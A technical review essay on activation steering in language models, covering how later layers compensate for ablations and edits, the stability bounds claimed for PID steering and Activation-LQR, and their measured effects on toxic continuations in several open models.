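An edit can have a weak effect on the output even if nothing compensated for it. Later layers may not use the edited direction, or the attribute may reach the output by a route that the edit didn't touch. To test for compensation, one can apply the edit and freeze the later components so that they produce the same outputs as in the unedited run. This sets R to zero. If the edit then has a larger effect, the later components had been compensating for it. If the effect is unchanged, they hadn't been, and if it is smaller, they had been strengthening it.

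The table applies this test to the two-dimensional examples. It gives the first coordinate after the next layer.

| What the next layer does | Unedited | Edited | Edited, layer frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.8 times the second coordinate | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Moves 90% of the way back to 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0 |

The constraint fails in the normal edited run in both rows. Freezing makes no difference in the top row, but in the bottom row it restores the full effect of the edit because the layer's unedited output was zero.

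Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ran this test on GPT-2 Small. They used sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the name copying. Ablating all three reduced the lead of the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing those eight heads at their unedited outputs lowered the lead by a further 0.57. Freezing eight heads chosen by the paper's search method lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 ± 0.37.

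This is good evidence of compensation, at least for one well-studied task in a small, old model. Normalisation doesn't explain it, because the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed. The evidence is thinner beyond this task. Their scores agreed in direction with measured repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

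Freezing shows that a component's response matters, but not whether the component switches on when something is missing or always follows the same rule. Finding that out requires varying the size of the edit. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to a range of values, described by a number λ. At λ = 1 the neurons keep their normal values, at λ = −1 they take the values from the opposite statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between.

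They then measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the verdict. If a component switched on only when the signal disappeared, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. For 68 of the 81, a straight line with a reliable slope fitted instead:

contribution = constant + γλ.

The slope γ was negative for 52 components, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for the other 16. A counterweight with a constant of 0 and a γ of −0.5 contributes −0.5 in the normal run, nothing at the midpoint and +0.5 when the signal is reversed. The component applies the same rule in all three cases, even though the change in its contribution looks like a rescue. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at intermediate values reasonably well.

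The layer that moves the first coordinate 90% of the way back to 2 outputs 1.8 minus 0.9 times that coordinate. This formula gives zero for the unedited activation and 1.8 for the edited one, so the layer needs no mechanism for detecting the edit. On this account, Gong and colleagues' term "dormant" is a little misleading for the backup heads, since those heads were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads on the same GPT-2 task, and the seven that followed the straight-line rule were all counterweights.

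The response was linear only between λ = −1 and λ = 1, and levelled off beyond that. Within this range, one could measure γ and enlarge the edit to match, but an edit large enough to overcome strong counterweights may well lie outside it. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one kind of question, read the answer at a single token, and chose directions associated with words for truth and falsehood. The share of counterweights could be quite different for other questions, tokens or directions.

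Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures measure different things. Rushing and Nanda removed a head's output and measured normalisation's effect as a share of the head's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues instead swapped in a value from the opposite statement, which need not shorten the vector.

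### What happens to steering edits

Ablation studies show that later layers can compensate for a missing component. Steering usually pushes the residual stream along a chosen direction rather than removing a component, so separate experiments are needed to test whether later layers compensate for it too.

The closest parallel to the worry about LiSeCo comes from diffusion language models, which start with a row of mask tokens and replace them with words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *Subliminal Clocks* (Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) found that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, carry a signal of how much of the text they have filled in. Probes could read this signal from single activations at every layer. To change it, Rulli and colleagues subtracted the average activation for the current stage and added the average for another stage at all tokens.

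After an edit at layer 6 of LLaDA, the probe readings drifted back layer by layer, and in the final blocks they were almost the same as without the edit. Only an extreme target, such as one indicating that the text was complete, left a lasting difference. Consistent with this, edits at early layers had little effect on the output beyond that of a random push of the same length. At layer 29, moving the signal towards "nearly finished" made the model more confident, and moving it the other way made it less confident.

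So an early edit can satisfy a probe at its own layer and leave almost no trace in the readings at the top. However, this signal is unusually easy to rebuild, because the mask tokens are still in the input after the edit and later layers can estimate their number again. The readings are also averages over tokens, so opposite errors could cancel. And a drift back to normal could mean either that later layers respond to the edit or that they would have written the correct value anyway and diluted the edit. Freezing the later layers would distinguish between these explanations.

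Shih and colleagues tested whether later layers convert a steering vector into a representation of their own, in which case its effect should survive subtracting the vector afterward. They used function vectors, built by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. They added each vector at its usual early layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, across two models and four word tasks, the effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. By those depths, unrelated function vectors also affected the answer.

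In the notation above, R carried the task effect without θ only near the end. This is evidence against the idea that the model takes a small steering edit and develops it further. It doesn't show that the layers in between compensated for the edit, and compensation would make the test harder to interpret. In the example where a layer undoes 90% of the edit, removing the edit afterwards gives 1.8 + 2 = 3.8, well above the unedited value of 2. The effect could therefore vanish either because the later layers never converted the edit or because they had already counteracted it.

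The function vectors were also far larger than anything the models produce themselves. They were 77 times as long as the typical difference between the shuffled and correct runs in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. When shortened to that typical length, they achieved less than 2% of the reference improvement. This would happen if later layers overwrite or outweigh small edits, but it would also happen if the early position mattered little.

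An edit can keep working and still become undetectable along the probe directions at later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning, one layer at a time, and tracked the change each vector caused at all later layers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the change one layer later pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with an average cosine similarity to the mean change of at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The similarity fell at higher layers, but it stayed above 0.3 and rose again near the top.

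Even so, the change was almost at right angles to the vectors that training had found for those later layers. An edit at layer 10 does not turn into the edit someone would have made at layer 20. If the same holds for probes, satisfying the constraint at layer 10 is weak evidence about the probe reading at layer 20, even when the edit has its intended effect on the text. This experiment has a selection effect because training kept only vectors that improved the final answers, so their effects had to survive the later layers. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it would not detect a change that shrank but kept its direction.

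Editing at the last layer avoids the problem, because no later layer remains and R is zero, but it also limits what steering can do. In the Qwen model, the last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without steering, gave about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an edit can last. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 256 out of 65,536. Morise used one to build steering vectors that make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ask a particular kind of question, for example about how to implement a proposal. To test the effect on later layers, Morise ran the model on a prepared text and added the vector once, at layer 16. Morise then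 used separate autoencoders at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31 to identify the active features and measure how far their pattern was from that of the target questions.

At all five layers, the pattern's distance from the target changed smoothly with the strength of the edit, along a roughly U-shaped curve, so the later layers had not erased the edit. Each layer has its own autoencoder, so the distances are not comparable between layers, and the curves don't show what fraction of the edit survived. But the strength that brought the pattern closest to the target was similar at all five layers. If the later layers had undone 90% of the edit, the best strength would probably be much higher at layer 31 than at layer 16.

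Depth may explain part of the difference from the diffusion models, since an edit at layer 16 passes through fewer layers than one at layer 6. The kind of attribute probably matters too. The instruction in Morise's task didn't specify which kind of question to ask, so it didn't contradict the edit, whereas the input to the diffusion models keeps supplying the number of masks. This suggests that steering is harder to sustain when it goes against the prompt than when the prompt leaves a choice open. Safety constraints often have to work against the prompt, for instance when a user asks for something abusive.

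Yet an edit that contradicts the input can hold if later layers depend on the place where it was made. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to apply a series of moves and write down the state after each one, including a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activation at layer 12 without changing the written text. The model then computed the next state from the flipped bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for similar edits in other directions. The prompt still contained the earlier moves, so the information needed to recover the original bit remained available.

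Under the first set of rules, blocking a single attention link at layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. Training had made the later computation depend on one stored value, so changing that value was enough to change the result. If a designer could show that toxicity also reaches the output through one known link, that link would be a good place to put a constraint, but an accurate probe is not enough to show this.

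## Does a controller that works across layers carry the guarantee to the output?

Later layers can weaken or cancel an edit, so an obvious remedy is to extend the theorem to cover them. Two methods do this with standard tools from control engineering. Nguyen and colleagues base PID steering on the proportional-integral-derivative controller. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, base Activation-LQR on the linear quadratic regulator, which plans a whole sequence of corrections at once. Both methods come with a bound on an error as it passes from layer to layer, up to the top of the model.

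### Steering vectors as proportional control

A proportional controller applies a correction u = p·e, where the error e is the setpoint minus the current state and the gain p sets how strongly the controller reacts. Ordinary steering adds λr to the activation, where r is the difference between the desired and undesired mean activations. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the two formulas match if r is treated as the error and λ as the gain. The setpoint at each layer is then the average activation for, say, harmless prompts, and the layers correspond to time steps.

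Renaming the method lets us apply a century of theory about how errors behave under such a controller, but the vectors, strength and text stay the same. To apply that theory, we need an equation for the error.

Take N pairs of prompts, one desired and one undesired in each pair, with activations xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻. Steering adds u(k) to every undesired activation before the next layer f processes it:

xᵢ⁻(k+1) = fᵢ(xᵢ⁻(k) + u(k)).

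The error of a pair is eᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻, so the edited activation differs from the desired one by u − eᵢ. Near xᵢ⁺, the Jacobian Aᵢ (the matrix saying how a small change in the layer's input changes its output) approximates the layer, which gives

eᵢ(k+1) ≈ Aᵢ(k)(eᵢ(k) − u(k)).

Averaging over the pairs then yields

e(k+1) = A(k)(e(k) − u(k)) + w(k),

where e and A are now averages. The disturbance w appears because the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. It equals the average of (Aᵢ − A)(eᵢ − e), so it is large when pairs with unusual errors also have unusual Jacobians.

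This derivation uses the same function fᵢ for both prompts in a pair. In a transformer, however, attention makes a layer's output at one token position depend on the activations at other positions, which differ between a toxic prompt and a harmless one. Even if the two current activations were identical, the next layer would make them differ again. The formula for w should include this effect but omits it.

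Nguyen and colleagues also count directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along r, as proportional control. It fits the equation poorly because the amount it removes depends on the activation, whereas u in the equation is the same vector for every prompt.

### What remains of the error

The theorem for proportional control establishes input-to-state stability. A system has this property if its error never exceeds the sum of two terms, one that starts from the initial error and fades to zero, and one that depends only on the largest disturbance. Let M be the largest factor by which any A(k) can lengthen a vector. If q = M|1 − p| is below 1, then

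‖e(k)‖ ≤ qᵏ‖e(0)‖ + wmax/(1 − q).

Suppose the error is a single number, with A = 1.1, gain p = 0.5 and disturbance w = 0.2 at every layer. Without steering, the error would grow by 10% plus 0.2 at each layer. With steering, it follows e(k+1) = 0.55e(k) + 0.2 and settles at 0.2/0.45 = 0.444. A proportional controller responds only to error, so it can offset a constant disturbance only while some error remains. A higher gain leaves less error, but in this example the system becomes unstable at p = 1.91, and the error settles above 0.1 for every gain below that.

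The integral term removes the leftover error by adding up all past errors and correcting in proportion to the sum:

u(k) = p·e(k) + h·(e(0) + … + e(k−1)).

The sum keeps changing until the error is zero, and it can then hold a correction in place with no error remaining. In the example, the correction settles at 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18. Each edit moves the activation 0.18 past the target, and the next layer's disturbance brings it back exactly onto the target. When a layer partly undoes an edit, the edit has to overshoot like this for the activation to end up on target.

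A sum of past errors also takes time to shrink. The table shows the error in the example at every second layer, starting from 1.

| Layer | Proportional only | With h = 0.2 | With h = 0.046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.46 | −0.45 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.45 | −0.24 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With h = 0.2, the error overshoots to −0.45, as far from zero as the leftover error that the integral term was meant to remove. The smaller value comes from the paper's formula for the fastest convergence, (1 − q)²/(4M), and works much better here.

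The derivative term, d·(e(k) − e(k−1)), weakens the correction while the error is falling quickly, which should reduce the overshoot. With h = 0.2, adding d = 0.4 lowers the peak in the example only from 0.45 to 0.43. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the derivative term never makes the first overshoot larger, but their proof compares the controllers with and without it over a single step and assumes both reached that point by the same path.

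All these end states assume that A and w settle to constant values. A language model has only a few dozen layers, each with its own weights, so the disturbance may have changed a lot by the time the sum has adapted to it. The paper's main text attributes the remaining error only to disturbances that no edit could produce. The appendix correctly adds a second source, the change in the disturbance from one layer to the next.

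To check the theory, Nguyen and colleagues tracked how much of the average error still pointed in its original direction, in a randomly initialised model with 150 layers and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With proportional steering, this error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term removed the offset but caused overshoot, which the derivative term reduced. The linear theory predicts this general pattern, but the test covers only one direction and would miss any error that had turned into another.

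### Gaps in the stability results

The published proof for the integral term contains a sign error. The proof replaces the vectors with their lengths and bounds them with a two-by-two matrix whose rows are (q, Mh) and (1, 1). The determinant of this matrix is q − Mh, but the proof uses q + Mh. With the correct value, the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1 for every positive h, so the bound grows from layer to layer and the proof fails.

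Correcting the algebra would not be enough to fix the proposition, because its condition uses only lengths, which have no sign, and an integral term helps only if it pushes against the error. When the error is a single number and A is a positive constant, the paper's condition q + Mh < 1 ensures stability. But with A = −1.1, p = 0.5 and h = 0.2, the condition also holds (0.55 + 0.22 = 0.77), yet the error eventually grows by about 13% per layer. The proposition therefore needs a further assumption, roughly that layers do not reverse the errors they receive. The stability theorem for the full PID controller builds on this result and has the same gap.

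The conditions are restrictive in practice. For p = 1, the paper's stability intervals allow integral gains from −0.23 to 0.23 for Gemma-2-9B and from −0.1355 to 0.1355 for Gemma-2-2B. (The intervals should exclude negative values, because a negative h makes the error grow whenever A is positive.) The limit is 1/M, so M must be about 4.3 for the larger model and 7.4 for the smaller one. For Gemma-2-2B, the theorem then covers only proportional gains between 0.86 and 1.14. That range excludes steering at half strength and p = 0, which Nguyen and colleagues also tried. The theorem gives no reason to expect such settings to work well, though they may, because its condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

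Another appendix puts everything the linear approximation leaves out into w. This remainder grows with the square of the distance between the edited activation and the desired one. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the remainder is bounded because the controller keeps the errors bounded. But the theorem guarantees bounded errors only if w is already bounded, so the argument is circular unless the errors start small enough. If we add a remainder of 0.2e² to the proportional example, the error settles at 0.61 instead of 0.444, and an error that starts above 1.64 grows without limit.

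Even a correct proof that the error is bounded would be of little use without numbers, because nearly any error stays finite over 26 layers. To tell whether the edited activations end up close to their targets, we would need to know the size of w, which the paper doesn't estimate.

### A timetable instead of a thermostat

The error in these results is an average over training prompts. Suppose two prompts have errors of 3 and −1 in some direction. An edit that subtracts 1 from both reduces their average error from 1 to zero, but it leaves errors of 2 and −2, so the second prompt is further from its target than before. The average also does not include prompts from new users.

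Nguyen and colleagues compute the steering vectors in advance. They run training prompts through the model, measure the average error left by the edits so far, and use it to calculate the vector for the next layer. This is feedback, but it happens only while they fit the vectors. Once the model is in use, the method adds the stored vectors to the activations without measuring anything about the current prompt.

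PID steering is open-loop control while the model writes, and Skifstad and colleagues also classify it that way. Its integral term can cancel a disturbance that the training prompts share on average, but it cannot respond to one specific to the current prompt. Using it is like letting a thermostat run one house for a day, recording when the boiler came on, and installing that timetable in every house on the street. The timetable would reflect feedback from the first house but could not respond to an open window in another.

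*Closing the Loop*, a later paper on music generation, applies PID steering in separate "spatial" and "temporal" forms. Only the temporal form adjusts the steering strength at each step of generation.

### Planning the edits with linearised layers

Activation-LQR measures the current activation and uses a model of the later layers to choose its response. LiSeCo leaves out the layer dynamics so that it can solve a simple problem at each layer. Skifstad and colleagues keep the dynamics but approximate each layer by its Jacobian.

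Let δₖ be the deviation of an activation from its target path at layer k. The linear approximation is δₖ₊₁ = Aₖδₖ + uₖ, with the edit now added after the layer. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) chooses all the edits together to minimise a sum of penalties, with a weight Q on squared deviations, a weight R on squared edits and a separate weight on the final deviation. For a linear system the exact solution is uₖ = −Kₖδₖ, and a calculation called the Riccati recursion gives the gains Kₖ. If the activation is a single number, the recursion is

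Kₖ = AₖSₖ₊₁/(Sₖ₊₁ + R),

Sₖ = Q + Aₖ²·R·Sₖ₊₁/(Sₖ₊₁ + R).

Here Sₖ is the total penalty, at layer k and all later layers, for a deviation of size 1 at layer k. The calculation starts at the last layer, where S is the final weight, and works backwards. With A = 1.1 and all the weights equal to 1, the gain is 0.55 for the last edit and 0.68 for the edit before it, and it levels off at 0.70 for earlier edits. Early gains are higher because an early deviation has more layers in which to grow and incur penalties.

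At a gain of 0.70, each layer shrinks a deviation to 0.40 of its previous size. A constant disturbance of 0.2 would still leave an error of about 0.33, because the method doesn't add up past errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' terms, Activation-LQR is itself a proportional controller with calculated gains.

In a real model, δ has thousands of entries and K is a matrix. Skifstad and colleagues don't try to correct every entry. They take the direction vₖ of the mean difference between benign and toxic prompts, read off the current activation's component along it, vₖ·zₖ, and compare this with a setpoint βₖ. The setpoint is λ times the length of the mean difference at that layer, so a single number λ sets the strength for the whole model. The edit is

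uₖ = (βₖ − vₖ·zₖ) Kₖvₖ.

The vector Kₖvₖ is the same for every prompt and token. Activation-LQR therefore adds a fixed direction at each layer, as ordinary steering does, but with a strength that depends on the current activation. It is closed-loop control, since the strength changes if the reading does. The contribution of K is to turn and rescale the direction in view of what later layers will do with it. (Skifstad and colleagues store the full matrices, which take up 2 GB for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although storing the products Kₖvₖ would be enough for this formula.)

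The method has a single target value, whereas LiSeCo allows a range. If an activation already scores as more benign than the target, the formula pushes it back towards toxicity.

### The tracking bound

Theorem 4.2 in the paper by Skifstad and colleagues bounds the deviation from the average path of benign prompts. In slightly simplified notation,

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k,1)‖·‖δ₁‖ + Σ ‖Φ(k,i+1)‖·(‖εᵢ‖ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²),

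where the sum runs over the layers i below k.

The matrix Φ(k,j) is the product of the controlled layers A − K from j to k − 1. It determines how much of a deviation at layer j remains at layer k. The first term is therefore the initial deviation of the current prompt after the layers in between have reduced or enlarged it.

The residual εᵢ arises because feeding the average activation at one layer, say layer 10, through the next layer doesn't give the average activation at layer 11. The last term accounts for the curvature of the layers. Lᵢ bounds how fast the linear approximation gets worse, and the approximation's error grows with the square of the deviation.

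Suppose the activation is a single number, each controlled layer shrinks deviations to 0.4 of their size, ε is 0.1 and L is 0.2. A deviation of 1 is then at most 0.6 at the next layer and 0.38 at the one after that. The bound levels off near 0.17. If the controlled layers shrink deviations only to 0.9 of their size and the initial deviation is 2, the bound grows to 2.3, then 2.7, and continues to grow. So the theorem is useful only when the control is strong enough relative to the curvature and the prompt starts near the average.

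The derivation is sound, but it applies to a different controller from the one in the experiments. The theorem assumes uₖ = −Kₖδₖ, which corrects the entire deviation, while the deployed formula responds only to the component along vₖ. Suppose A multiplies everything by 1.1 and K multiplies everything by 0.7. The theorem's controller then shrinks every deviation to 0.4 of its size at each layer. If v stays the same from layer to layer, the deployed controller does this only to the component along v. A deviation at right angles to v grows by 10% per layer and is almost eleven times as large after 25 layers. When A mixes directions, some of that deviation can feed back into the component along v.

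A good reason not to deploy the theorem's controller is that perfect tracking would remove what the user asked about along with the toxicity. If every prompt ended exactly on the average benign path, all prompts would have the same final activation and therefore the same distribution over next tokens.

A corollary bounds the error in the reading, vₖ·zₖ − βₖ, which is closer to the real aim. However, its proof keeps the theorem's full correction and requires the average path's readings to equal βₖ exactly. In practice λ sets βₖ, and the paper varies λ without changing the average path, so the path's readings will not generally equal βₖ.

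LiSeCo can already set a probe's reading exactly at the last layer by editing there. An approximate bound on a similar reading is a weaker guarantee. The advantage of planning across layers is that it allows smaller edits.

Like PID steering's analysis, the bound ends at the last transformer block, before the model computes token probabilities. The planning also covers only one forward pass. Skifstad and colleagues apply the controller again for each new token and suggest treating sampling randomness as a disturbance, but the bound has no term for that randomness.

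### How linear the layers are

Computing Jacobians for every prompt and token would be far too slow, so Skifstad and colleagues compute them once, around the average benign path, and reuse the gains. This works only if a layer's Jacobian is similar at other activations. They sampled 50 Jacobians per layer in Gemma-2-2B and scored pairs of them for similarity from 0 to 1. Similarity was about 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle layers, where it was around 0.5 for prompts about the same concept, clouds.

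The lower scores in the middle layers are a problem because steering often works best there. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that the same gains will suit both activations. The score compares the main directions of the Jacobians' outputs, weighted by strength, but doesn't account for which inputs produce those outputs. For example, suppose one matrix copies the first coordinate of a vector into the first coordinate of the result, another copies the second coordinate there, and both set everything else to zero. Their score is 1, but for an edit of (1, 0), the first matrix returns (1, 0) and the second returns (0, 0).

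Skifstad and colleagues tested the tracking bound more directly by having the controller follow reference paths in Gemma-2-2B. In ten randomly chosen runs, the deviation stayed below the bound at every layer. The bound depends on the curvature constants Lᵢ, which nobody knows for a real model, so they used the largest value observed in a sample. A prompt that leads into a more strongly curved region could push the deviation above the bound, so the test supports the estimate for similar runs but does not certify the model. The test also used the full correction from the theorem, not the formula they deploy against toxicity.

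On prompts unlike those used to build the reference path, such as Japanese text steered along a path built from prompts about code, the linear approximation was worse and the bound became looser. The actual deviation remained stable, which is reassuring about the controller's behaviour. But the looser bound makes the guarantee least informative on unfamiliar prompts, and these are the ones for which a user would most want a guarantee.

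### Toxicity in the generated text

Both groups tested their methods on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and had a separate classifier score the continuations. Nguyen and colleagues report that PID steering cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% for Llama-3-8B. Most of this reduction does not depend on the integral and derivative terms, since Mean-AcT, a form of activation transport that adds mean differences fitted layer by layer, reached 0.68% and 1.21% without them. The differences between the two methods are comparable to the reported spread between runs, which was 0.21 points for both methods on Gemma and 0.4 to 0.5 points on Llama.

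Skifstad and colleagues reran PID steering (as PID-AcT, its combination with Mean-AcT) and compared it with Activation-LQR. They also built an online PID controller, which measures the activation while the model generates text. The table gives their results, including perplexity, which measures fluency, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Method | Toxic texts | Perplexity | MMLU |
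|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Unsteered | 4.16% | 8.95 | 54.5% |
| | PID-AcT | 0.86% | 8.20 | 54.0% |
| | Online PID | 0.80% | 11.68 | 53.2% |
| | Activation-LQR | 0.18% | 12.26 | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Unsteered | 5.14% | 6.74 | 66.0% |
| | PID-AcT | 0.70% | 7.59 | 66.8% |
| | Online PID | 0.66% | 8.10 | 65.8% |
| | Activation-LQR | 0.12% | 8.35 | 67.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Unsteered | 3.26% | 8.30 | 79.4% |
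| | PID-AcT | 3.52% | 8.99 | 78.5% |
| | Online PID | 0.60% | 8.17 | 78.6% |
| | Activation-LQR | 0.12% | 9.01 | 78.5% |

The two groups' figures for PID steering are fairly close on the two models they both tested. Nguyen and colleagues reported no toxicity results for Qwen-2.5-14B. PID steering had no measurable effect on that model, since 3.52% and 3.26% are within the spread between runs. Mean-AcT also failed on it, with 3.64%, so the problem is probably the mean-difference vectors that both methods use.

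The reruns of rival methods deserve some caution. In the paper's truthfulness results, two baselines, PID-AcT and Linear-AcT, each have the same truthfulness, informativeness and combined scores for Gemma-2-2B as for Llama-3-8B, down to the second decimal and the spreads. This is almost certainly a copying mistake. It affects methods that Activation-LQR is supposed to beat, but it doesn't show that the toxicity figures are wrong.

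Activation-LQR produced the fewest toxic texts in all three models. On Qwen-2.5-14B, 6 of 5,000 texts (0.12%) were toxic, compared with 163 for the unsteered model. The reduction was proportionally smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, where the share fell from 5.64% to 1.12%.

The loss of fluency varied a good deal between models. Perplexity rose by 9% on Qwen-2.5-14B, by 37% on Gemma-2-2B, and from 8.96 to 22.35 on Qwen-2.5-3B. Steering to reduce toxicity barely changed MMLU scores. When Skifstad and colleagues steered for truthful answers instead, Activation-LQR improved truthfulness scores considerably but lowered MMLU from 78.8% to 71.7% on Qwen-2.5-14B and from 82.8% to 75.4% on Qwen-2.5-32B.

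The fall from 3.52% to 0.60% on Qwen-2.5-14B could come from the online PID controller's online measurement or from its different setpoint. PID-AcT works from the average activation of benign prompts, whereas the online version aims for a reading of λ times the length of the mean difference, with λ tuned for the task. Separating the two effects would require running stored and online corrections with the same setpoint.

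A robotics study gives some independent support for feedback. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive steering in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. Fixed steering raised the path of the robot's arm but often made the task fail. Adjusting the steering strength during the movement kept the path higher and still let the robot finish. A robot arm is a favourable case because its height is easy to measure, unlike toxicity.

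Skifstad and colleagues compared online PID and Activation-LQR at equal setpoints, using only highly toxic prompts. On Llama-3-8B, 39.7% of the unsteered continuations were toxic. At λ = 1, online PID reduced this to 2.7%, but Activation-LQR reduced it only to 13.2%, probably because LQR also penalises the size of its edits and so stops short of the setpoint. At λ = 2.5, Activation-LQR reached 1.3%, with slightly more varied text than online PID produced at λ = 1. Planning ahead, as LQR does, thus seems to give a better trade-off between toxicity and variety when the steering has to be strong, as the theory of smaller edits would suggest.

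Even with a single controller, the same λ can affect the text by different amounts for different concepts. Skifstad and colleagues used Activation-LQR to steer stories towards football and church at the same time, with the same λ for both. At λ = 1, football appeared in 61% of the stories and church in 18%. At λ = 2.5, the figures were 90% and 62%. Both setpoints followed the same rule at every layer, so λ, like LiSeCo's α, needs to be calibrated against generated text for each concept.

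## What happens to a constraint once a token has been sampled?

The bounds for PID steering and Activation-LQR extend no further than the last layer of one forward pass. The model then samples a token, discards the vector that produced it, and starts the next pass from the new token's row of the embedding matrix. That row is the same whether or not anyone steered the previous pass.

### What the next step inherits

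The next forward pass receives only the sampled token and the keys and values in the attention cache. An edit after layer 15 leaves the cache entries of layers 1 to 15 unchanged, and the next token's activation after layer 15 depends only on those entries and the token's embedding. The edit can therefore change that activation only by changing which token the model samples, and the activation can still lie outside the allowed region.

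Layers 16 and up read keys and values computed from the edited vector, but also everything else in the cache. Cheng and Amo Alonso apply LiSeCo to the representation of the token being generated, so most of the prompt stays unedited at every layer. An attention head that attended equally to all positions would average over them. If each of 200 prompt tokens contributed one unit of some attribute and steered tokens contributed none, the head would still pick up 0.8 units after 50 steered tokens and 0.5 after 200. Real attention is much less even, so the prompt's influence may fade faster than this or hardly at all.

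Morise measured how a single edit at layer 16 affects the next step. In one condition, the model had to follow a prepared text, so the next token was the same with and without the edit. The distance between the active features and those of the target questions still varied with the strength of the edit, almost as it had one step earlier. But the measurement covered a window of four tokens that still included the edited one, so Morise concludes that little carries over in the hidden state. The architecture rules out any carryover at the edited layer while the next token is fixed.

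In the other condition, the model continued from the token it had picked under the edit, and the curves were again very similar. Morise infers that the edit has to be repeated at every step to keep its effect. This is right for the state at layer 16, but it doesn't settle whether the text stays steered, because the window combined one new token with three old ones. The next-step measurement also left out the higher layers, where the edited keys and values take effect.

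### Why a bound on an activation cannot exclude a word

Softmax gives every token a positive probability as long as the logits are finite. Every activation in the allowed region is a finite vector, and the later layers turn it into finite logits, so every insult in the vocabulary keeps a positive probability at every point of the region. By the chain rule, so does every toxic text that fits within the length limit. (In 32-bit arithmetic, probabilities below about 10⁻⁴⁵ round to zero, but this has nothing to do with the edit.)

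This argument rules out certainty, but a constraint could still make unwanted tokens rare enough for practical purposes. A token whose logit is 13.8 below the highest one has a probability of at most about one in a million, since exp(−13.8) ≈ 10⁻⁶. But a thousand such tokens could together have a probability of 0.1%, and a bound on a probe score at layer 15 does not guarantee a logit gap of any size.

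Truncated sampling can exclude a word completely. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo with a strict top-p setting of p = 0.3. After "So long and thanks for", this setting would keep only "all", even though the model gives "the" a probability of 0.33. The same would happen with an unsteered model. Steering can help by pushing an insult below the cut-off, but LiSeCo's theorem doesn't constrain how words rank, and top-p never discards the top-ranked word. All the steering methods in the comparison used this setting, so it doesn't favour LiSeCo, but the same edits could let more toxic text through with looser sampling.

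A decoder can also ban chosen words by setting their logits to minus infinity. This guarantees that those words won't appear, but not that the behaviour they stand for will stop. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, studied ways to make reasoning models double-check their work less often. In one example, banning words such as "Wait" led the model to do its checking in Chinese.

### From a failure rate per token to a failure rate per text

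Suppose a token "fails" if it adds something toxic to the text, and steering reduces the average failure rate to 0.1% per token. If failures are independent, the probability that a 500-token text contains none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.606, so about 39% of such texts contain at least one.

Even if the failures aren't independent, the chance of at least one is at most the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), which here is 500 × 0.1% = 50%. The actual chance depends on how often failures occur together.

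| How failures occur, at an average rate of 0.1% per token | Texts of 500 tokens with at least one |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same text | 50% |
| Independently | 39% |
| In runs of ten tokens on average | 5% |
| All in the same few texts | 0.1% |

Whether 39% is right therefore depends on what the tester measured. If 0.1% is the chance that a token fails given that all earlier tokens were clean, 39% is right even if failures aren't independent, because the chain rule multiplies the chance that each token is clean given that the earlier ones were. Scoring random tokens from finished texts instead gives the average failure rate, which also counts tokens that failed because earlier ones had.

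For the union bound to guarantee that fewer than 1% of texts fail, the failure rate per token would have to be at most 0.002%. LiSeCo's theorem doesn't give a per-token failure rate.

The same arithmetic has been used to argue against language models in general. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) trace this argument to Yann LeCun, who said in 2023 that a chance of error at each token makes long outputs bound to go wrong. They object that errors are neither independent nor evenly spread across tokens. They cite work finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context, and suggest that the serious errors happen at these tokens.

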